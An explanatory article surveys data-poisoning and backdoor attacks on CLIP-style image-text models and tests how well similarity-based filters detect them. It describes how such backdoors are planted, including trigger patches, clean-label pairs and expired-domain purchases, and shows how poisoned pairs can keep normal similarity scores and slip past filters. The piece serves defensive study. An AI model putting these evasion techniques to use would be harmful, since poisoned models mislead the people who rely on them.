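# Poisoned training pairs that look natural: how well similarity-based detection holds up against adaptive attacks

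## What is a poisoned image-text pair, and why might similarity give it away?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker plants a small number of examples where a developer will collect them and train the model on them, so the attacker needs no access to the model or the computers that train it. Models that learn from images and text together are vulnerable because developers train them on millions of captioned pictures from the web that no person has reviewed.

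An image-text pair is a training example made up of an image and its caption or other accompanying text. A poisoned pair is one that an attacker planted or altered to change what a model learns from the dataset. Many defences search for poisoned pairs by measuring how well the image and text match, or how closely a pair resembles others in the dataset.

### How CLIP learns from pairs

The usual test subject is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in January 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Its two neural networks are an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns a caption into a list of the same length. Each list is called an embedding, and one can picture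 it as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. After training, the arrows for a picture and a suitable caption point in similar directions.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Researchers usually scale every embedding to length one, which makes the cosine similarity of two embeddings equal to their inner product. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between its image embedding and its text embedding.

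Training is contrastive, meaning that the model learns by telling right pairings from wrong ones. A batch of *N* pairs allows *N*² combinations of an image with a caption, of which *N* are real and the rest are wrong. Training raises the similarity of the real combinations and lowers that of the wrong ones. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the quantity that training minimises as

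$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

Here *I<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of the *j*-th image, *T<sub>j</sub>* is the embedding of its caption, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The temperature *τ*, which is adjusted during training, sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect the loss. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability that the model assigns to an image's own caption out of all *N* captions in the batch. Each fraction in the second sum is the probability that it assigns to a caption's own image out of all *N* images. The loss shrinks towards zero as these probabilities approach 1. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768,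 so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

The formula has no term for whether a caption is true. It treats any image and caption paired in the training data as a match, which an attacker can exploit.

CLIP also has no fixed list of categories. In zero-shot classification, a user writes one caption per category, such as "A photo of a banana.", and assigns each photograph to the caption with which it has the highest cosine similarity. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Anyone who can push an image's embedding towards captions about bananas can therefore make the classifier label that image a banana.

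### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Attackers can exploit this in two ways. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify a chosen image or concept, for instance by classifying one photograph of a dog as a basketball. A backdoor is a learned false association that takes effect only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a visual pattern, a word or a concept.

Bansal and colleagues give a standard example of a backdoor. The attacker puts the same small patch on assorted photographs and pairs them with captions about bananas. Training has to bring each image close to its caption, and the model can do this for all the pairs by associating the patch with bananas, since the photographs share only the patch and the captions share only the subject of bananas. The trained model still recognises an ordinary photograph of a dog, but classifies the dog as a banana when the patch is added to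 the corner.

With 1,500 such pairs among 3 million, the victim model (the model trained on the poisoned data) classified 99.94% of patched test images as bananas. Its accuracy on clean images was about 19%, which is low compared with the original CLIP but normal for a training set of this size, so a user who checked only clean images would have noticed nothing wrong. The damage was visible in the embeddings, however. Bansal and colleagues compared each test image with a copy containing a second trigger, one invisible to the eye. The cosine similarity between the two embeddings was about 0.8 in a clean model and about 0.19 in the poisoned model.

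*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study poisoning and backdoor attacks on models that learn from images and text contrastively. Its attacker can only add a small number of pairs to the training set, and cannot change the training procedure or control how the model is later used. Earlier attacks on classifiers trained on human-labelled data typically poisoned around 1% of the data. At such rates, an attacker on CLIP would have to modify about a million images. Carlini and Terzis thought this unrealistic and studied attacks 100 to 10,000 times smaller.

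For targeted poisoning, they picked a random image and a random ImageNet class as the wrong label, then measured how often the trained model gave the image that label. Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million, 15 pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoors needed more poisoned pairs because the false association has to carry over to images the model has never seen. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, or 0.01%, the backdoor worked in 50% of cases.

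Within the range Carlini and Terzis tested, the number of poisoned pairs seems to matter more than their share of the data, so a larger dataset may offer little protection. When they held the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million, the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong until the dataset reached about a million pairs and then weakened. Larger models were also easier to backdoor than smaller ones.

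Bansal and colleagues later measured a much stronger effect with the same numbers of poisoned pairs. The attack succeeded 95.26% of the time with 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, and 98.1% with 300. The two groups trained their models with different settings, so neither set of figures applies to every model, but both found that poisoning a tiny fraction of the dataset is enough to be dangerous.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

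Large image-text datasets often circulate as lists of captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. Anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can therefore serve whatever images they like from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public dataset of this kind.

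That is the share Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoors, but they assumed a more powerful attacker, who chooses both the image and the caption. Someone who buys a domain controls only the images, because the captions are fixed in the published list. An attacker who posts new images online with their own text comes closer to controlling both, but has no guarantee that a dataset will include them. As of 2023, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset.

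Recent work assumes the attacker knows more. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can add or alter pairs and who knows the training task, the type of victim model, the sources of the data and every published defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must get past, so in their adaptive tests Li and colleagues also give the attacker a full description of their own defence.

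The defender in this set-up filters the dataset before training. They can score pairs with a reference encoder, a separately trained model such as a public copy of CLIP. They do not know whether the data contain poison, how much there might be, or what the attacker wants. They also cannot examine the victim model for odd behaviour, because it has not been trained yet.

### Why a crude poisoned pair stands out

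A crude poisoned pair joins an image to a caption that does not describe it, such as a patched photograph of a dog with the caption "a photo of a banana". Training on this pair teaches the victim model to associate the patch with bananas. A reference encoder that never trained on the poisoned data has not learned this association, so it should give the pair a low CLIP score, as it would any dog photo with the wrong caption.

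Yang, He and colleagues (2022) measured the difference in similarity between clean and poisoned pairs in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They poisoned an image-search model by pairing sheep captions with aeroplane pictures, so that searches for sheep would return aeroplanes. They then scored all the training pairs with a different CLIP model. Clean pairs centred on a cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) of about 0.75 and poisoned pairs on about 0.85, which correspond to CLIP scores of roughly 0.25 and 0.15. Even a good caption scores nowhere near 1, so the detector has to separate clean pairs from poisoned ones within a narrow range of scores.

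In this case the band was wide enough for filtering to work. Yang and colleagues discarded every pair with a distance above 0.80 and trained again. The average rank of the first aeroplane in the results for a sheep query went from about 2 to about 49, close to its rank in the original CLIP model before any poisoning. Searches on other subjects worked about as well as in a clean model.

A poisoned pair may also stand out from its neighbours. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that clean pairs from one category, such as cats, resemble each other and pull the model in the same direction during training, while poisoned pairs do not resemble the clean examples around them. A similarity-based detector relies on either the fit between image and text or the pair's closeness to neighbouring examples.

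Similarity-based detection can also flag honest data. Radford and colleagues found that many of the "titles" in an older collection of 100 million photographs were filenames generated automatically by cameras. These filenames don't describe the photographs, but nobody meant any harm by them. Developers already clean their data to reduce this kind of noise, for example by removing duplicate images. Carlini and Terzis point out that this cleaning was never meant as a security mechanism and that an attacker can evade it.

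### How to tell whether a detector works

Researchers use three numbers to judge a detector. Poison recall is the share of poisoned pairs the detector removes, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs it removes. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the victim model does what the attacker wanted. Measuring it requires training a model on the pairs the detector left in.

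Recall means little without the false-positive rate, the share of clean pairs a filter discards, since a filter that discards the entire dataset has a recall of 100%. Clean pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones, so even a low false-positive rate can remove many clean pairs. At a rate of 5%, a developer with 3 million pairs discards about 150,000 clean ones to find perhaps 300 poisoned ones.

Even high recall at a low price may leave the attack intact. Li and colleagues ran into this with an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, in which their filter caught 91.33% of the poisoned pairs. In a control experiment they removed only the poisoned pairs that the filter had detected, and the attack still succeeded 78.98% of the time. When they removed all of them, it succeeded 1.55% of the time. The figures of Bansal and colleagues suggest how this can happen. A detector that finds 95% of 1,500 poisoned pairs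 leaves 75 in place, and 75 were enough for a success rate above 95%. (The survivors of a filter are not a random sample, so the comparison is only rough.)

The attack success rate after filtering is informative only when compared with the rate for an undefended model. CorruptEncoder, another attack in Li and colleagues' tests, succeeded only 0.02% of the time before any filtering, so a rate near zero afterwards doesn't show that the filter worked.

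### When the caption fits

Yang and colleagues attribute their filter's success to the mismatch between image and text in the poisoned pairs. But a model trained with a contrastive loss can learn to associate a trigger with a target without any mismatch, as long as the two repeatedly appear together. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger to images whose captions already name the target and leaves the captions unchanged.

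Bansal and colleagues added a small patch to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas, and left the captions unchanged. A typical poisoned pair would be a picture of a banana with the patch on it and a caption about a banana. The attack still succeeded on 83.58% of test images, compared with 99.94% for the version with mismatched captions. This raises the question of whether similarity-based detection works when the caption fits the image.

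## What do similarity-based detectors measure?

Whether a detector can catch a patched banana with a banana caption depends on what the detector computes. The four detectors in this section all score every pair, then use a rule to decide from the score whether to trust the pair. Each score is based on an assumption about how poison differs from clean data. Li and colleagues point out that such filters judge each pair separately, even when its score depends on the pairs around it.

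### A threshold on the CLIP score

The simplest detector computes each pair's CLIP score with a reference encoder and removes the pairs below a threshold. The defender can use a fixed score as the threshold, as Yang, He and colleagues did, or remove a fixed share of the dataset, such as the lowest-scoring 5%. Dataset builders use the same filter for quality control, for example in LAION-400M.

The filter works if the attacker's caption does not describe the image and the reference encoder gives the pair a low similarity score. Both conditions hold for the patch attack of Carlini and Terzis. When Li and colleagues filtered a dataset poisoned with that attack, they removed 97.4% of the poisoned pairs and 4.55% of the clean ones.

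An invented example shows how quickly this performance falls as the captions improve. Suppose that the CLIP scores of clean pairs follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A defender who removes the lowest 5% of clean pairs sets the threshold *t* at about 0.218. If the scores of the poisoned pairs have the same spread *σ* around a mean of *μ*, the share of poison that falls below the threshold is

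$$\text{poison recall} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. With 300 poisoned pairs in the dataset, the results are:

| Mean CLIP score of the poisoned pairs | Share caught | Poisoned pairs left in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 91% | 26 |
| 0.28 | 11% | 268 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 285 |
| 0.35 | 0.4% | 299 |

When the poisoned pairs have a mean similarity of 0.30, the filter catches 5% of them, no better than discarding 5% of the dataset at random. At a mean of 0.35 it does worse than chance, because the poisoned pairs match better than the average clean pair. Raising the threshold helps little. To catch 91% of the poison at a mean of 0.28, the defender would have to raise it to about 0.348 and discard 83% of the clean data.

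Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and the defender cannot see the poison's score distribution when choosing the threshold. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) make this objection to CLIP-score filtering in *Better Safe than Sorry*. The threshold that removes the poison without discarding much clean data depends on the type of attack, which the defender does not know in advance. The filter also needs a clean reference encoder.

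### Local density

A second kind of detector measures how isolated a pair's image is among other examples, regardless of whether the image matches its caption. Huang, Erfani and colleagues developed this approach for CLIP in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, using existing statistical methods for finding outliers in any kind of data.

The basic quantity is the *k*-distance, the distance from an embedding to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. A large *k*-distance means that the embedding lies in a sparse region. But some regions of clean data are sparser than others, so a fixed limit on the *k*-distance could flag honest pairs on unusual subjects. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing an embedding *q* with its own neighbours:

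$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

Here NN<sub>*k*</sub>(*q*) is the set of *q*'s *k* nearest neighbours. If *q*'s region is as dense as its neighbours' regions, the score is about 1. If, for example, its *k*-distance were 0.9 and each neighbour's were 0.6, the score would be 1.5.

A third measure, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each ratio in the sum to the power of the estimated number of dimensions that the data occupy around that neighbour. It does this because sparsity grows faster with spacing in higher dimensions. Points spaced 1.5 times as far apart are 1.5², or 2.25, times as sparse on a flat surface and about 5 times as sparse in four dimensions. SLOF in effect treats the data as one-dimensional everywhere.

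To apply these measures, Huang and colleagues first train a CLIP model on the untrusted dataset, including the poisoned pairs. They draw random batches of 2,048 pairs and compute each image's score from its 16 nearest neighbours among the image and text embeddings in the batch. They then rank the whole dataset by score, remove the highest-scoring pairs and train a new model from scratch on the rest.

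The method relies on the assumption that poisoned images end up in sparse neighbourhoods. Huang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the trigger is a strong feature that all the poisoned images share, so the trained model places them together, far from clean images. Second, poisoned pairs are rare. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a poisoned pair in a batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one, in which case its nearest neighbours are clean and distant.

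Rarity mattered less than this argument suggests. Huang and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random poisoned pair gets a higher score than a random clean pair, so 50% is chance level. For the patch attack, SLOF's AUC was 99.86% with 0.01% of the data poisoned and 99.87% with 5% poisoned, which puts about a hundred poisoned pairs in each batch. It fell to 63% only when 10% of the data was poisoned, and using 256 neighbours instead of 16 raised it to 99.99%.

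The main experiments used the 2.3 million pairs still online from Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a web dataset. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, DAO reached an AUC of at least 98.7% on nine of the study's ten attacks, which included invisible triggers, several triggers at once and targeted poisoning. A defender would discard only 0.28% of the clean data to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs from the patch attack.

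The tenth, the clean-label attack, had an AUC of 97.06%, and catching 95% of the poison would also discard 11.45% of the clean pairs. On CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million pairs, the AUC for this attack fell to 89.66%. Captions that fit the images therefore made the poison harder to find, but did not hide it from this method. With a newer type of image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the AUC for the same attack was only 70.82%, although the attack succeeded just 19% of the time with that encoder. Huang and colleagues recommend using a ResNet-50 to find the poison, whatever encoder the final model will have.

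They also tested whether the filter stops the attacks by removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining. Seven of the nine attacks then succeeded less than 1% of the time, including the clean-label attack, which fell from 95% to zero. The other two were a trigger made with a photo filter, which succeeded 9.6% of the time, and a combination of three triggers with different targets, which succeeded 15% of the time. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most one percentage point, partly because many of the outliers were useless for training, such as placeholder images reading "this image is no longer available" paired with the original photo's caption.

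Scoring the dataset took about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors, compared with 4.1 and 11.2 hours for two older detectors designed for labelled data. That time does not include training the model that supplies the embeddings, which takes roughly 100 processor-hours, or about a day on the same four processors. The defender then has to train a second model on the cleaned data.

It is unclear how well these results carry over to other set-ups. When Li and colleagues ran the detector on a sample of 100,000 pairs from CC3M, it caught only 4.8% of the pairs from the patch attack.

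### Questions to a vision-language model

A CLIP score reduces the comparison of an image and its text to one number. A vision-language model, which answers questions about an image in words, allows a more detailed check. *VDC* (Versatile Data Cleanser; Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds a detector from three modules. The first generates questions about the image, the second has a multimodal language model answer them, and the third evaluates whether the answers are consistent with the label.

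For a patched photograph of a dog labelled "banana", one could ask what the main object is and whether there is any fruit in the picture. The answers would describe a dog and no fruit, and the inconsistency would give the example away. (The questions here are invented for illustration.)

VDC detects what Zhu and colleagues call visual-linguistic inconsistency. They found it in both backdoor examples and crowd workers' labelling mistakes, so they designed VDC to clean up both, along with mixtures of the two. Like CLIP-score filtering, it relies on the poisoned text being wrong about the picture. A better model may detect subtler errors, but that doesn't help when the caption is accurate, such as one that correctly names a banana.

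Web captions are often loosely related to their images, so a demanding check also discards many clean pairs. In tests by Li and colleagues, VDC caught 98.4% of the pairs from the patch attack, one percentage point more than the CLIP-score filter, but it discarded 31% of the clean pairs, while the CLIP-score filter discarded under 5%. Li and colleagues also describe related filters that have a model write a new caption for each image and compare it with the original.

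### Splitting the data during training

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman's defence, SafeCLIP, also measures the similarity between a pair's image and text, but with the model that the defender is training. It divides the dataset into a safe set and a risky set and revises the division during training, whereas a filter selects the pairs to delete only once.

Training begins with a warm-up of five epochs (passes through the data) in which the image encoder learns from images alone and the text encoder from captions alone. This moves similar images closer together and similar captions closer together, but does not yet link images to their captions. If an attacker has paired a picture of a cat with a caption about a plane, the picture moves towards other pictures of cats and the caption towards other captions about planes.

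The model is then trained once on all the pairs with the ordinary CLIP loss, at a very low learning rate, so each pair changes it only slightly. This is enough to link large groups of images and captions, such as cat pictures and cat captions, while the few poisoned pairs have little effect.

Next comes the split. SafeCLIP computes the cosine similarity *s<sub>i</sub>* of every pair and fits a Gaussian mixture, meaning two bell curves that together reproduce the distribution of the similarities as closely as possible. If *H* is the curve with the higher mean and *L* the one with the lower mean, the probability that pair *i* belongs to the higher curve is

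$$p_i=\frac{\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)}{\pi_H\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_H,\sigma_H^2)+\pi_L\,\mathcal{N}(s_i;\mu_L,\sigma_L^2)}$$

where 𝒩 is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance, and each *π* is the share of the data that its curve accounts for. Pairs with a probability above 0.9 go into the safe set and all others into the risky set. Because the cut applies to a probability, the corresponding similarity adjusts itself to each dataset, which avoids part of the threshold problem in CLIP-score filtering.

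From then on, the model learns image-text associations only from the safe set. It still learns from the images and captions in the risky set, but separately. After every epoch, SafeCLIP recomputes the similarities and uses them to select a safe set that is 1% larger, so a poisoned pair that got into the safe set can drop out later.

The first split is strict. In a test on a million pairs from CC3M, of which 0.05% were poisoned, about 11% of the data entered the safe set, and 0.000375% of that set was poisoned. When Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman lowered the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, the safe set grew to 45% of the data and its poisoned share rose about seventeenfold. With the threshold at 0.9, the safe set had grown to 80% of the data by the end of 64 epochs of training.

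On the full CC3M dataset, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to zero and the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100% to zero. Average zero-shot accuracy across ten test datasets was 0.9 points higher than with ordinary training.

Huang and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran SafeCLIP with its published settings. It stopped the patch attack completely, but the clean-label attack still succeeded 19.9% of the time and targeted poisoning 100% of the time. Their test isn't neutral, because they were comparing SafeCLIP with their own method, but the clean-label result is expected from SafeCLIP's design. The warm-up separates an image from its caption only if the two belong to different categories. A patched image of a banana and a caption about bananas move to matching groups, and the low-rate pass then links them. The AUC of SafeCLIP's detection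 step was 46.93% for the clean-label attack, slightly below chance, compared with 83.42% for the patch attack.

### Reference encoder or victim model

A poisoned pair's similarity score depends on which model computes it. A reference encoder should give a low score to an image of a dog with a trigger patch and a banana caption, but a victim model that has learned the backdoor may score the pair as high as a clean one, or higher.

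This change can happen early in training. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained an ordinary CLIP model on data with 0.01% poison and could no longer separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones after a single epoch. In their warm-up tests, only 0.09% of the poisoned pairs ended up in the safe set after one low-rate pass with the CLIP loss. A second pass raised this to 6.8%. Skipping the warm-up raised it to 12.28%, because the model had not yet learned to connect images with captions and its similarities were not very informative.

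The choice of model probably explains why some sources describe poison as abnormally dissimilar and others as abnormally similar. Yang, He and colleagues used a separate CLIP model and found poisoned pairs less similar than clean ones. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, write that poisoned pairs tend to show "unusually strong cross-modal similarity" because training binds the trigger tightly to the target. That reasoning applies to a victim model and gives no reason to expect high scores from a reference encoder.

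However, Kuniyilh and Machacy's review is weak evidence for how often this happens. They attribute the observation to CleanCLIP, which they present as a filter that detects suspicious similarities, but Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman describe CleanCLIP as a method that repairs an already poisoned model by training it further on clean data.

A defender who confuses the two situations can remove clean pairs and keep nearly all the poison. Suppose, in the invented example, that the defender takes the scores from a victim model and the poisoned pairs have a mean score of 0.35. Removing the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs then catches 0.4% of the poison. Removing the highest-scoring 5% instead would catch about 26%, but would also delete the best-matched clean pairs.

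CLIP-score filtering and VDC both use external models, so they depend on a mismatch that such a model can detect. SafeCLIP uses the victim model but has to measure similarity before that model learns the false association. The density method of Huang and colleagues instead needs embeddings from a model that has finished training on the poison, because learning the backdoor moves the poisoned images into a separate region of the embedding space.

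Bansal and colleagues found that their invisible trigger moved an image's embedding far less in a clean model than in the poisoned one, so a density detector that relied on a reference encoder would have a much weaker signal to detect. Li and colleagues used a public CLIP model to measure the density around images. For four of five stealthy attacks, this method caught between 3% and 7% of the poison at a false-positive rate of 5%, which is close to chance.

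Using the victim model's embeddings also requires a defender who filters before training to train a model just to find the poisoned pairs.

A reference encoder avoids that extra work, but it helps only if it has not learned the same false association from its own training data. Public encoders also learn from web data that nobody has fully checked, and Huang and colleagues found signs of an accidental backdoor in a public model trained on CC12M.

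## How can a pair look ordinary and still teach a false association?

The detectors described so far judge pairs one at a time. But a single pair barely changes a model that learns from millions of them, so an attack relies on the combined effect of many pairs. An attacker can therefore try to make each pair look less suspicious without reducing how much it contributes to the attack.

The false association in the patched-banana example comes from what 1,500 correctly captioned pairs have in common, and nobody could discover that by looking at one pair.

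### How training adds pairs together

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change to the parameters would increase the loss fastest. Training computes the gradient for a batch and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Pairs reinforce each other when their gradients point in similar directions and cancel out when their gradients point in opposite directions.

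Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, worked out what this sum contains for a simplified CLIP in which each encoder only multiplies its input by a matrix. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th image and *x̃<sub>i</sub>* is its text, both written as vectors, the data enter each training step through a single matrix:

$$S=\frac{1}{C_n}\left(\sum_{i}\beta_i\,x_i\tilde{x}_i^{\top}-\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\,x_i\tilde{x}_j^{\top}\right)$$

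The first sum runs over the real pairs and the second over the wrong combinations. The weights *β* depend on how well the model already matches each combination, and *C<sub>n</sub>* is a constant that depends on the number of pairs. With the simplest loss, *S* is the covariance between image features and text features. Each entry measures how much more often an image feature and a text feature occur together than their separate frequencies would predict.

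Suppose one image feature is the patch and one text feature is the word "banana". If 1,500 of 3 million pairs have both, and 0.1% of all captions mention bananas, their covariance is 0.0005 − 0.0005 × 0.001, or just under 0.0005. The covariance is practically the same whether the patched photographs show bananas or dogs, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the picture.

Accidental errors do less damage because they don't all teach the same false association. Nakada and colleagues proved that, with the simplest loss, training recovers the true associations even when many pairs are wrong, as long as a substantial share are right. Their proof assumes that the image and text in a wrong pair are unrelated. Camera filenames attached to random photographs roughly meet this assumption, but poisoned pairs don't, because they all repeat the same error.

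CLIP's loss gives more weight to pairs that the model cannot yet match. In the half of the loss that matches images to captions, a pair's effect on its own similarity is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption. At the start of training, *p* is about 1/32,768 for every pair in a batch of 32,768, so a plausible poisoned pair has about as much effect as an implausible one. Once the model has learned to recognise bananas, it can match an image of a banana with the trigger patch to its caption without using the patch, so the pair has less effect. This may be why the clean-label attack of Bansal and colleagues succeeded less often than the version with mismatched captions.

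### From a successful attack to a shared pattern

Li and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound on the influence that a successful attack must have. They write *D<sub>c</sub>* for the clean pairs, *D<sub>p</sub>* for the poisoned pairs and 𝒜(*D*) for the model that results from training on dataset *D*. *J* is any number that rises as the model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour more strongly. The attack succeeds if

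$$\Delta J = J(\mathcal{A}(D_c\cup D_p)) - J(\mathcal{A}(D_c)) \geq \kappa$$

where *κ* is the smallest increase that the attacker needs. Both models train with the same random choices, so the poison is the only difference between them.

The next step divides this increase among the shared attack patterns. A shared attack pattern *z* is something that a set of poisoned pairs repeats, such as a trigger or a link from a source concept to a target. It can take different words or pixels in each pair. If *Z* is the set of all such patterns and *ε* is the poisoned share of the dataset, then

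$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon\sum_{z\in Z} I(z)$$

*I*(*z*) is the share of poisoned pairs that carry the pattern, multiplied by those pairs' average contribution to the attack. The split uses a first-order approximation, which estimates each pair's effect separately and adds the estimates. The remainder *R* covers everything else, including interactions between pairs and effects that belong to no shared pattern.

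Li and colleagues then assume that the remainder is too small to make the attack succeed alone, that is, |*R*| < *κ*. The patterns together must supply the rest of the increase, and the most influential pattern must contribute at least the average:

$$\max_{z\in Z} I(z)\;\geq\;\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|Z|}\;>\;0$$

In an invented example, *κ* is 0.5, |*R*| is 0.1 and the attack has a single pattern. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, *ε* is 0.0001 and *I*(*z*) must be at least 4,000. If the attacker controlled 1% of the dataset, the minimum would be 40. A small set of poisoned pairs therefore needs an influence far out of proportion to its size. But spreading the effect over four patterns lowers the minimum for the strongest one from 4,000 to 1,000, so the bound is less demanding for attacks with many patterns.

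### When gradients reinforce each other

The bound does not explain where the influence comes from. For that, Li and colleagues look at a single linear layer of the victim model, which multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. For pair *i*, let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the layer's input, which represents the pair at that point in the network, and let *δ<sub>i</sub>* be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The pair's gradient for *W* is the product of the two, and the inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors:

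$$g_i=\delta_i h_i^{\top},\qquad \langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

Two pairs reinforce each other if the layer represents them similarly and the loss pushes their outputs in similar directions. The cosine between their gradients for *W* is the cosine between their inputs multiplied by the cosine between their output gradients. For example, if the inputs have a cosine of 0.625 and the output gradients a cosine of 0.8, the gradients for *W* have a cosine of 0.5. Poisoned pairs with a common target tend to have similar output gradients because training moves all their images towards the same text. An attacker who made these gradients less alike would weaken the pairs' combined effect.

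For one small training step, ignoring the step size, the contribution of a pattern is

$$I(z)=-p_z\langle\nabla_W J,\bar{g}_z\rangle,\qquad |I(z)|\leq p_z\,\|\nabla_W J\|\,\|\bar{g}_z\|$$

Here *p<sub>z</sub>* is the share of poisoned pairs that carry the pattern, *ḡ<sub>z</sub>* is the mean gradient of those pairs, and ∇<sub>*W*</sub>*J* is the direction that strengthens the attack fastest. The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient. The contribution can be large only if the pattern is common among the poisoned pairs and the pairs that carry it have a large mean gradient.

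The length of the mean gradient depends on how well the individual gradients agree. If *n* gradients each have length 1 and the average cosine between two of them is *c*, then

$$\|\bar{g}_z\|=\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

For 300 poisoned pairs, this gives:

| Average cosine between two gradients | Length of the mean gradient | Relative to unrelated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.115 | 2.0 |
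| 0.1 | 0.321 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.708 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 17.3 |

When the pairs' gradients have an average cosine of 0.5, their combined push is about twelve times as strong as when they are unrelated. Each pair's gradient still has length 1 in every row, so no single pair has to look different.

The same arithmetic suggests how 300 poisoned pairs can prevail among 3 million. If their gradients each have length 1 and a pairwise cosine of 0.5, the sum has a length of about 212. If the clean gradients also had length 1 but pointed in random directions in a layer with a million parameters, their sum would be about 1,730 long, but its component along the attacker's direction would typically be only about 1.7. Real clean gradients are not random, because pairs from the same category reinforce each other, as *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*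 argues. But if no clean picture contains the patch, little in the clean data counteracts a link between the patch and bananas.

### Why a normal CLIP score sets no limit

A pattern's influence depends on how many poisoned pairs contain it and how closely their gradients align, and a pair's CLIP score measures neither. For example, two sets of 300 pairs might have a CLIP score of 0.30 for every pair. The first set covers 300 unrelated subjects, while every pair in the second has the patch and a caption about bananas. Only the second set teaches a backdoor, but a CLIP-score filter treats both sets the same.

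Li and colleagues extend this argument to filters that question a vision-language model and to those that measure local density. The argument shows only that a strong attack can have a normal score. Some strong attacks, such as the patch attack with mismatched captions, have abnormal scores. The argument also applies less clearly to density than to the CLIP score, because density depends on neighbouring examples and can change when examples share a pattern that the embeddings reflect.

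Two papers on choosing training data, neither of them about attacks, also distinguish a pair's similarity from its effect on training. According to *Data-Efficient Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining* (2024), groups of similar pairs produce a large combined gradient, and the pair at the centre of each group ends up with the highest CLIP score. A high score can therefore accompany a strong collective effect. *Variance Alignment Score* (2024) reports that the CLIP score is an inefficient measure of how informative a pair is for training.

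Li and colleagues tested five attacks at three strengths each, keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed and changing only how strongly each pair promoted the target. The weakest versions succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, and the strongest 70% to 100%. Even for the strongest versions, a CLIP-score threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs would have caught only 2% to 13% of the poisoned pairs.

One of this test's five results, a 2% catch rate for BadCLIP (an attack with an optimised visual trigger), is doubtful. In the paper's main comparison, a CLIP-score filter removed 97.73% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs and only 3.6% of the clean ones, and the paper does not explain the difference. For the other four attacks, the filter caught less than 10% of the poisoned pairs in the main comparison too.

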